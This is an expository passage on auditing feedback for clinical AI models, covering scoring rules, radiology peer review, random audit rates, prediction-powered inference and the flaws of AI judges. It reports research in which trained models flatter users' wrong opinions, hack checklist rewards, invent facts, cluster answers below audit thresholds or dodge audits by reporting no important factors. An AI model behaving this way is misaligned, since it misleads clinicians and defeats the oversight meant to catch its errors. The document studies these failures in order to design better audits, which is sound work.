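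On a real question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, early forecasts were too high in the way this rule encourages. Sempere and Lawsen don't think forecasters did this on purpose, since people can learn from their scores without knowing why a habit improves them. A hospital could make the same mistake by averaging the scores of physicians' daily relapse forecasts until each case closes. Cases with an early relapse would close quickly, so physicians would get better scores by overstating the risk.

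### Predicting other forecasters

Scoring rules of this kind only work if the correct answer eventually becomes known. For questions where it doesn't, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reciprocal Scoring* that forecasters be scored on how well they predict other forecasters' answers. The organiser divides people with good records into two groups that can't communicate, and each person tries to predict the other group's median forecast. If they expect the other group to be careful and unbiased, their best guess at its median is their own best estimate of the truth.

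Their first study tested the method on ten questions whose answers later became known, such as the price of oil and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India on a given day. After exclusions, it had 1,284 participants, recruited online and randomly assigned to three groups. In one group, the five people with the best Brier scores won $100 each. In another, the prizes went to the five whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of 17 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in an earlier IARPA tournament. In the third, the prizes went to people chosen at random.

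The table shows each group's typical error, in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, so lower is better. For the second column, people also had to say how high or low the result might be.

| Group | Error, central forecast | Error, full range | Median time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prizes by lot | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
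| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

People who predicted the superforecasters' forecasts were about as accurate in their central forecasts as people who predicted the outcome, but somewhat less accurate over the full range. Both groups were more accurate than people who had no incentive to be accurate. The bottom row supports using track records, because people chosen for their results in an earlier tournament were again the most accurate. They also spent over three times as long on the task, so track records may partly measure effort.

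The superforecasters in this study expected to be scored on real outcomes, so the people predicting their forecasts had a target tied to the truth. That link is missing for questions that never resolve.

The second study was closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with strong records estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19, and how 13 policies or combinations of policies would change that number. Their bonus depended on how close their estimates came to the other team's median. The two teams had no contact but ranked the policies similarly (a correlation of 0.83). They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives in 2020, more than 40,000.

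Nobody can check those estimates directly, but the forecasts of total deaths could later be checked against reported deaths. The median forecast was 280,000 deaths for 2020 and about 110,000 for 2021. The country reported almost 379,000 in 2020 and almost 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021, so the teams' agreement did not guarantee accuracy.

The method also gives people some reasons to misreport. Of 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. A forecaster who expects the other group to be too optimistic scores better by sounding optimistic too. If everyone can score well by giving the same lazy answer, they may settle on it. Karger and colleagues argue that including someone known to work hard removes this temptation, provided the others expect careful work to lead everyone to the same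 answer.

Private information is a harder problem for expert users. A physician who notices something that isn't in the record would score better by ignoring it, because colleagues who see only the record don't know about it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information, so that each side will probably find the same facts. That works when the information is in a published article, but not when one physician saw it at the bedside. A hospital should limit reciprocal scoring to questions where all the raters have the same material.

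### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

Economists have proposed other ways to reward honest answers without knowing the truth. The simplest is to pay two raters when they agree, but this discourages unusual reports. Suppose a radiologist sees a subtle fracture and thinks there is a 40% chance that a colleague would report it. The radiologist then expects a 40% chance of being paid for reporting the fracture and a 60% chance for calling the scan normal.

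Peer prediction corrects this by treating each report as a forecast of what the colleague will say. Suppose past scans show that when one radiologist reports a fracture, the second does so 40% of the time, and when the first reports a normal scan, the second reports a fracture 3% of the time. The operator turns the first radiologist's report into the matching forecast and gives it a Brier score when the colleague's report comes in. For the radiologist who saw the fracture, the expected penalties are:

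reporting the fracture: 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24

reporting a normal scan: 0.4 × 0.97² + 0.6 × 0.03² ≈ 0.38

A radiologist now scores better by reporting honestly, as long as the colleague is honest too. But if all the radiologists call every scan normal, each gets a penalty of only 0.03², or about 0.001, while a lone radiologist who reports the fracture gets a penalty of 0.16. Raters can all settle on "normal" without conspiring, just by noticing that it tends to score well.

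The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004, asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. It then rewards answers that are more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = ln(actual share / average predicted share)

Suppose 100 physicians say whether two drugs are safe together. Sixty follow older guidance, answer yes and predict that 85% of the group will do the same. The other 40 have read a recent warning and answer no. They know that many colleagues haven't read it, so they predict that 60% will say yes. The method takes the geometric averages of the predictions, which are 74% for yes and 22% for no (they needn't add up to 100%). Physicians who said yes score ln(0.60/0.74) = −0.21, and those who said no score ln(0.40/0.22) ≈ 0.6. Everyone also gets a score for the accuracy of their prediction.

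The less popular answer does better here because its supporters know more about the majority than the majority knows about them. If nobody had read the warning, the method would have had no minority to reward. Karger and colleagues cite experiments in which the serum made answers to online surveys more honest, but honest answers can still be wrong. An operator who uses either method should mix in cases with known answers, so that raters who drift towards the popular answer score lower.

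### What radiologists report about one another

Raters may also not report errors they have seen. This can be tested in radiology, where many radiologists routinely score their colleagues' work. In the American College of Radiology's RADPEER programme, a radiologist reading a patient's new scan also looks at the previous scan and scores the earlier report. A score of 1 means agreement, and scores of 2 to 4 mean increasingly serious errors.

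*A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* (O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski, 2013) describes the use of this scale in a Canadian practice where software chose the cases at random. Reviewers disagreed with the earlier report in 12 of 1,705 cases (0.7%), whereas six earlier studies using RADPEER scores found rates between 2.9% and 4.4%. Reviewers skipped 24% of their assigned cases, and one skipped 74%. O'Keeffe and colleagues suspect that reviewers gave some minor errors a score of 1, since another study had found criticisms in the comments on reports that reviewers had marked as correct.

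Independent re-readings find many more disagreements than reviewers report. Brady cites a study in which two observers had major disagreements on 5% to 9% of plain X-rays from an emergency department. In O'Keeffe's practice, reviewers reported disagreements of any size on 1.0% of plain X-rays. Brady also describes a study in which three radiologists re-read 60 abdominal and pelvic CT scans without seeing the original reports. Their readings had major discrepancies with colleagues' reports in 26% of cases and with their own earlier reports in 32%. Under-reporting doesn't explain the whole gap, because the cases differ in difficulty and some disagreements are reasonable differences of opinion. But radiologists who differ from their own past reports on about a third of difficult scans are unlikely to agree with colleagues 99% of the time.

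Yacoub, Obara and Bova (2019), in *Integration of Peer Review in PACS Results in a Marked Increase*, studied 24 radiologists who began using a new review tool. The tool selected cases at random, hid the name of the colleague who wrote the report and ran inside their existing image-viewing software. The average rate of significant discrepancies they reported rose from 0.19% to 0.93%, while 14 radiologists who kept the old system reported none in either period. Because all three features changed at once, the fivefold rise can't be attributed to hiding names alone. Even the new rate is well below the rates found in independent re-readings.

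Removing scores may also help. At Lahey Hospital in Massachusetts, 40 radiologists stopped scoring one another and instead submitted errors and "great calls" anonymously, with no effect on anyone's performance evaluation. According to RSNA's *Peer Learning vs. Peer Review* (2018), reported discrepancies rose from 64 in the ten months before the change to 488 in the ten months after. Jennifer Broder, who led the change, said people had skipped cases with significant errors under the old system because they didn't want to submit a poor score. But volunteered cases can't be used to calculate an error rate, since nobody knows how many reports the radiologists looked at.

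The old scores weren't much use for judging individuals either. *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* notes that they very rarely identified a poorly performing radiologist. ACR's *RADPEER* page announces a replacement that combines review with this kind of shared learning.

Physicians may be franker about a model's errors than about a colleague's, because reporting the model doesn't hurt a colleague. But if a physician has already accepted the model's answer and signed the note, reporting the error means admitting their own mistake. An operator can make reporting easier by keeping individual ratings away from managers and storing them under a code instead of a name. The code still links each physician's ratings, so the operator can weight them by the physician's track record.

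## How the four kinds of feedback can be combined

A better form and a record of each physician's accuracy improve individual ratings, but the operator still doesn't know which approved answers were wrong. Ratings, reviews, panels and outcomes have different weaknesses, so an operator can use each to check the others.

### One scheme, from rating to outcome

The scheme begins with the cheapest signal and adds costlier ones for fewer and fewer cases:

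1. The operator stores every answer with the model version and the expert's rating. On a sample of cases, it also stores the opinion the expert gave before seeing the answer.
2. A random draw picks some answers for full review, whatever their ratings, because errors that everyone approves of would otherwise stay hidden. The reviewer sees neither the rating nor the first expert's opinion.
3. The operator sends more answers to review where experts differ, or where an AI judge contradicts them, and records each answer's chance of selection.
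4. If the reviewer and the first expert still disagree after exchanging reasons, a panel settles the case or marks it as indeterminate.
5. When an outcome arrives, the operator adds it beside the earlier labels. It replaces the training label only if no one's earlier decision could have distorted it. For patients whom doctors almost never test, the doctors' shared decision can fill the gap.

Suppose a model wrongly agrees with a physician that a mole is harmless, and the physician approves. The random draw picks this answer, and a second physician, working blind, calls the mole suspicious. The two can't agree, so the case goes to a panel, which recommends a biopsy. The biopsy finds a melanoma. The answer's training label changes from "right" to "wrong", and the second physician's track record improves.

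The operator should split the random audit by chance into two parts, one for training and one that developers never see.

| Signal | Trains the model | Routes cases | Tests the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval ratings | On tone, and on correctness only until a check replaces them | Yes | No |
| Disagreement among experts or with an AI judge | No | Yes | No |
| Random audit, open part | Yes | Sends unsettled cases to the panel | No |
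| Random audit, sealed part | No | Sends unsettled cases to the panel | Yes |
| Panel verdicts and sound outcomes | Yes, for open cases | No | Yes, for sealed cases |

The record should keep these signals in separate columns because they can conflict, as they did in a randomised trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs in which the system had raised a red alert about a clinician's notes. The panel rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5%. The trial found no evidence of a difference between its two arms in correct antibiotic use or new diagnoses of hypertension, though its estimates were imprecise. A model trained on acceptance would have learned to withhold advice that the panel thought sound, while an operator who had only the panel's verdicts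 might have expected a benefit that these outcomes didn't show.

### How many answers to check

Removing the reward model's preference for agreement directly may not eliminate the need for checking. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried a simple correction of this kind on leading reward models. It reduced the models' biases about length and expressions of uncertainty, but the researchers class sycophancy among the biases that resist it. The agreement penalty described earlier requires knowing which users are wrong, which the operator can learn only by checking.

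In the running example, suppose the operator trains on ratings but lets a check replace the rating whenever someone makes one. A checked answer earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Both models earn the same on the 850 questions where the physician is right, so only the other 150 matter. If reviewers check a share c of all answers at random, the expected rewards on those questions are:

agreeing with the wrong opinion: 0.75 × (1 − c) + 0 × c

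correcting it: 0.45 × (1 − c) + 1 × c

They are equal when 0.30 × (1 − c) = c, which gives c = 0.30/1.30 = 3/13. Accuracy is therefore rewarded more than approval once reviewers check more than about 23.1% of answers.

This share is large, but it applies only to answers used in training. An operator with a million answers can train on 5,000 randomly chosen ones and check about 1,150 of those.

The calculation assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. If a single reviewer shares the first physician's wrong opinion 15% of the time, the break-even share rises to 0.30/(1.30 − 2 × 0.15) = 30%, or 300 readings per 1,000 answers. Using the majority opinion of three such reviewers, whose mistakes are unrelated, lowers the break-even share to about 25% but takes roughly 760 readings. Using one reviewer first and a panel only for unsettled cases therefore takes far fewer readings than sending every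 audited answer to a panel.

Checking only the answers that got a thumbs-down seems to require even fewer checks. If reviewers check a share d of them, the average reward for a correction is 0.45 + 0.55d, because each check restores the reward for a right answer that the physician rejected. The average reward for agreement stays at 0.75, because a rejected wrong answer already scored zero and a check doesn't change that. Correction is rewarded more than agreement when 0.55d exceeds 0.30, so d must be above 6/11. The accurate model gets 167.5 thumbs-down per 1,000 answers, so this takes about 91 checks instead of 231.

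Because the operator checks only thumbs-down cases, no one examines the wrong answers that pleased the physician. The model that always agrees gives 112.5 of these per 1,000 answers, and they keep their full reward however many thumbs-down cases the operator checks. Training can also make wrong answers more persuasive. The table shows what happens if physicians start to approve of more wrong answers while still approving of 45% of corrections.

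| Approval of wrong agreement | Share to check at random | Share of thumbs-down to check |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 23% | 55% |
| 95% | 33% | 91% |
| 100% | 35% | Accuracy can only tie, even at 100% |

Random checking must cover a share g/(1 + g) of the answers, where g is the gap between the two approval rates. Since g can't exceed 1, checking half the answers is always enough if the checks are right.

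*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) analyses a similar weakness in audits where a model reports which factors influenced its answer and auditors concentrate on the ones it reports as important. A model that reports no important factors then avoids the audit. Rewarding the model for each factor it reports creates the opposite problem, since it can gain by inventing some. The fix is to set a minimum chance of audit that doesn't depend on the report. Similarly, an operator who wants to check thumbs-down cases first can do so in addition to a random audit.

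It seems that larger penalties for wrong answers would reduce the number of reviews needed. If a wrong answer caught by a check lost 9 points instead of earning zero, the break-even share would fall from 23% to about 2.9% (0.30/10.30). Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this trade-off in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained small language models on scores from a smaller reward model, except on audited answers. Two larger reward models scored those, and a penalty applied if the smaller model's score had been much too high. They kept the expected penalty constant, so rarer audits carried larger penalties.

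Classical deterrence theory predicts that all these combinations should work equally well. In the experiment, however, raising the audited share from 2% to 20% increased how often AI judges preferred the trained model's answers by about 4 percentage points, while rare audits with severe fines were barely better than no audits. Random audits helped as much per audit as audits aimed at suspicious answers. Wang and colleagues also found early evidence that models under targeted audits produced more answers just below the threshold that triggered a check. They used a pair of reward models as the standard of truth, so the exact figures may not apply to physicians' reviews, but the result is a reason not to rely on a few heavy penalties.

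Another danger is that successful auditing gets cut back. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models deterrence with an auditor that gains reward for each error it catches and loses some for each audit. Once errors become rare, auditing is no longer worthwhile, and when it stops, the incentive to make errors returns. A hospital will be similarly tempted to cut audits after months of clean results. It should set a minimum audit rate in advance and keep to it however few errors the audits find.

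The same checks can score the raters. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) compares paying raters based on spot checks alone with schemes that also reward agreement with other raters. In the schemes it examines, rewarding agreement never reduces the number of spot checks needed to make honesty the best policy, and may increase it.

### Correcting many cheap labels with a few costly ones

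For training, the share of answers that reviewers check is what matters. For measuring a model's accuracy, it is mostly the number, and cheap labels can make each check go further. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the average of the cheap labels over a large set and subtract their average error on a small set with trustworthy labels:

estimate = cheap average on the large set − (cheap average − true average on the checked set)

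Suppose an AI judge passes 8,300 of 10,000 answers, or 83%. Reviewers check another 400 answers drawn at random and find that 340 (85%) are right. The judge failed 17 of the right answers and passed 6 wrong ones, so it passed 329 of the 400 (82.25%). Its pass rate on the checked set was 2.75 points too low, and adding those points to 83% gives a corrected estimate of 85.75%.

The correction works even if the judge is badly biased, because the checked answers reveal the bias. The judge's accuracy affects only the margin of error:

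margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the judge's errors / 400 + variance of its verdicts / 10,000)

That comes to about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the 400 checks alone.

If the cheap labels are poor, they can make the estimate worse. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying them by a weight between 0 and 1, chosen from the data. The table uses the approval rates from the running example to compare the judge with physicians' ratings of the model that always agrees.

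| Cheap signal added to 400 checks | Margin at full weight | Margin at the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | ±3.5 points | ±3.5 points |
| AI judge | ±2.5 points | ±2.2 points |
| Approval ratings | ±4.4 points | ±3.5 points |

At the best weight, adding the judge makes 400 checks as informative as about 1,000. Adding the physicians' ratings makes them only as informative as about 410, because physicians approve of most wrong answers too. An operator can run this calculation on its own audit to see whether its experts' ratings are worth using as evidence of correctness.

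*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) reports a recent use of the method at Amazon to rank three versions of a search system by the relevance of their top results. With 100 human labels, which took experts two hours, and 8,400 AI judgements, the method produced a ranking that a live test then confirmed. The best version raised daily sales by about 4%. The AI judgements alone couldn't separate the versions, because the AI rated all three too highly. Adding AI judgements helps only up to a point. In a benchmark test with 30 human labels, 3,000 AI-judged queries gave nearly the same precision as 60,000.

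The checked answers must come from the same period and mix of cases as the rest. If the operator oversamples disputed answers, it has to apply the weights described earlier, as Zrnic and Candès do. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for how many true labels a comparison needs, and warns that planners who treat predictions as true labels will collect too few.

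### AI judges as stand-ins for experts

An AI judge can grade every answer, which no hospital's physicians could do, and some judges' grades closely match those of physicians. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* describes a judge at the Mayo Clinic that classified 93.1% of 1,285 exchanges between patients and an AI assistant the same way physician reviewers did. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) presents PrecepTron, a judge trained on physicians' scores that adapts to a particular panel's standards from a few examples and can run on a hospital's own hardware.

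When a judge only routes cases or contributes to a corrected estimate, the random audit measures its mistakes. The risk grows when its scores determine which model goes live or what the model learns. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) argue in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* that such a judge becomes part of the intervention it was built to measure. This includes informal use, as when a team compares two prompts and keeps the one with the higher score.

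Their example is an AI scribe that leaves out the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judge overlooks the omission and the team keeps the highest-scoring prompt, later notes may leave out such instructions at least as often as before.

The evidence that LLM judges overlook omissions is strong. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judge designs on pairs of clinical notes that differed in one fact. The judges ranked the flawed note below the intact one 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact had been deleted, where 50% is chance. Asking explicitly about completeness, changing the wording and taking several votes did not make the judges usable on single notes. Listing the facts in the transcript and checking each one against the note helped more,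 but the better of two such methods still found only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of intact notes.

Judges have similar trouble with answers to patients. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) reports that clinicians using a judge to choose which answers to review would still have to read over 90% of all answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones. Even when a judge and a clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they named the same main omission only 24.6% of the time.

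How well judges agree with physicians can also depend on the form of the question. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation of a paediatric decision-support system in which judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale but, when given a pass/fail prompt, passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. High overall agreement can hide a failure to catch unsafe answers. If clinicians rate 5 of 100 notes unsafe and a judge passes all 100, the judge still agrees with them on 95% of the notes.

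These weaknesses can change decisions. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested six openly available models on German hospital texts. When a judge replaced the expert panel, the winner changed in 41.7% of comparisons between two texts, and the judge missed 10.2% of clinical errors. In a test on conversations with missing information, Afrasyab found that judges also favoured models from their own provider, enough to change which model looked safest.

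Training on a judge's scores can do more damage. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model on medical questions, with a reward that added up points for checklist items. The model's checklist score on a separate medical benchmark rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on criteria physicians had written that were not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became four times as long, and one mentioned calling emergency services only after more than 2,000 characters.

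The checklist had rewarded this. When the researchers edited answers before any training, naming an extra item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. They grouped related items so that the model earned points only if all of them held, and added conditions that cancelled a group's points. These changes raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's score. An AI judge applied both sets of criteria, so the physicians wrote the standard but did not grade the answers.

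A judge's failure to penalise an error doesn't always make that error more common. The cheap reward models in the experiment by Wang and colleagues failed to penalise agreement with a user's wrong answer, yet training left that behaviour about as frequent as before. Training instead increased behaviour that the reward models scored more highly. One gave higher scores to confident detail, and the models trained on it invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests. An operator should therefore check what its judge over-rewards as well as what it fails to penalise. Editing a few hundred answers and watching the score, as described above, is an easy way to do this before training.

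### Sealed tests and rollback rules

Abou Mrad and colleagues accept that a judge may identify a promising change, but they want independent clinical evidence to decide whether it reaches patients. Their proposals fit the sealed part of the audit:

- Before testing, the team fixes the judge's model, prompt and criteria. In one audit of AI scribes, changing only the judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.
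- The new version and the one it would replace answer a sealed set of cases that never informed development.
- The assessors had no part in building the judge or choosing the new version. They don't know which system wrote an answer or how the judge scored it.
- The team sets the pass threshold in advance and examines harms and patient subgroups separately.
- A rollback rule, also set in advance, restores the old version if clinical performance falls short, even if the judge's scores have improved.

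A sealed set becomes less useful once developers use its results to guide the next revision, because they are then choosing versions that do well on those cases. The operator therefore needs a steady supply of new cases from the random audit. The set also has to be large enough for the threshold to be reliable. Assessors would need about 430 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious errors from 5% to 10%, if the two versions answered different questions.

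Before a judge affects care, the hospital can run it in what *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) calls silent mode, grading real cases without showing clinicians the results. After release, either the clinical model or the judge may change. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest regrading a fixed set of cases to detect changes in the judge, and having clinicians review fresh cases, including some the judge rejected. They would track disagreement between the judge and clinicians with a cumulative-sum chart, which adds up small departures from the expected rate until the total crosses a limit. Switching off a faulty judge can be dangerous if it has been blocking unsafe answers, so the hospital should test the fallback before release.

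The group describes its requirements as proposals that still need testing, and following all of them for every small change would be slow. It suggests matching the evidence to the risk. A blinded comparison on stored cases and a monitored rollout may be enough for a narrow change that is easy to reverse, while a broad, high-risk change needs a prospective study in the clinic.

To test whether AI judges can replace experts as a source of training labels, researchers could train two models that differ only in whether a judge or clinicians made the labels. The base model, cases, number of labels, training method and computing power would be the same. Researchers would compare the models prospectively on clinical measures that don't depend on the judge, with a limit set in advance on how much worse the judge-trained model may be. Abou Mrad and colleagues found no such comparison among the clinical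 models trained on judge scores. The closest study compared grading criteria that physicians had revised with automatically drafted ones, and only on benchmarks. A hospital that buys a finished model can't build the matching model for this trial, so it can compare the model only with current care and ask the vendor where the training labels came from.
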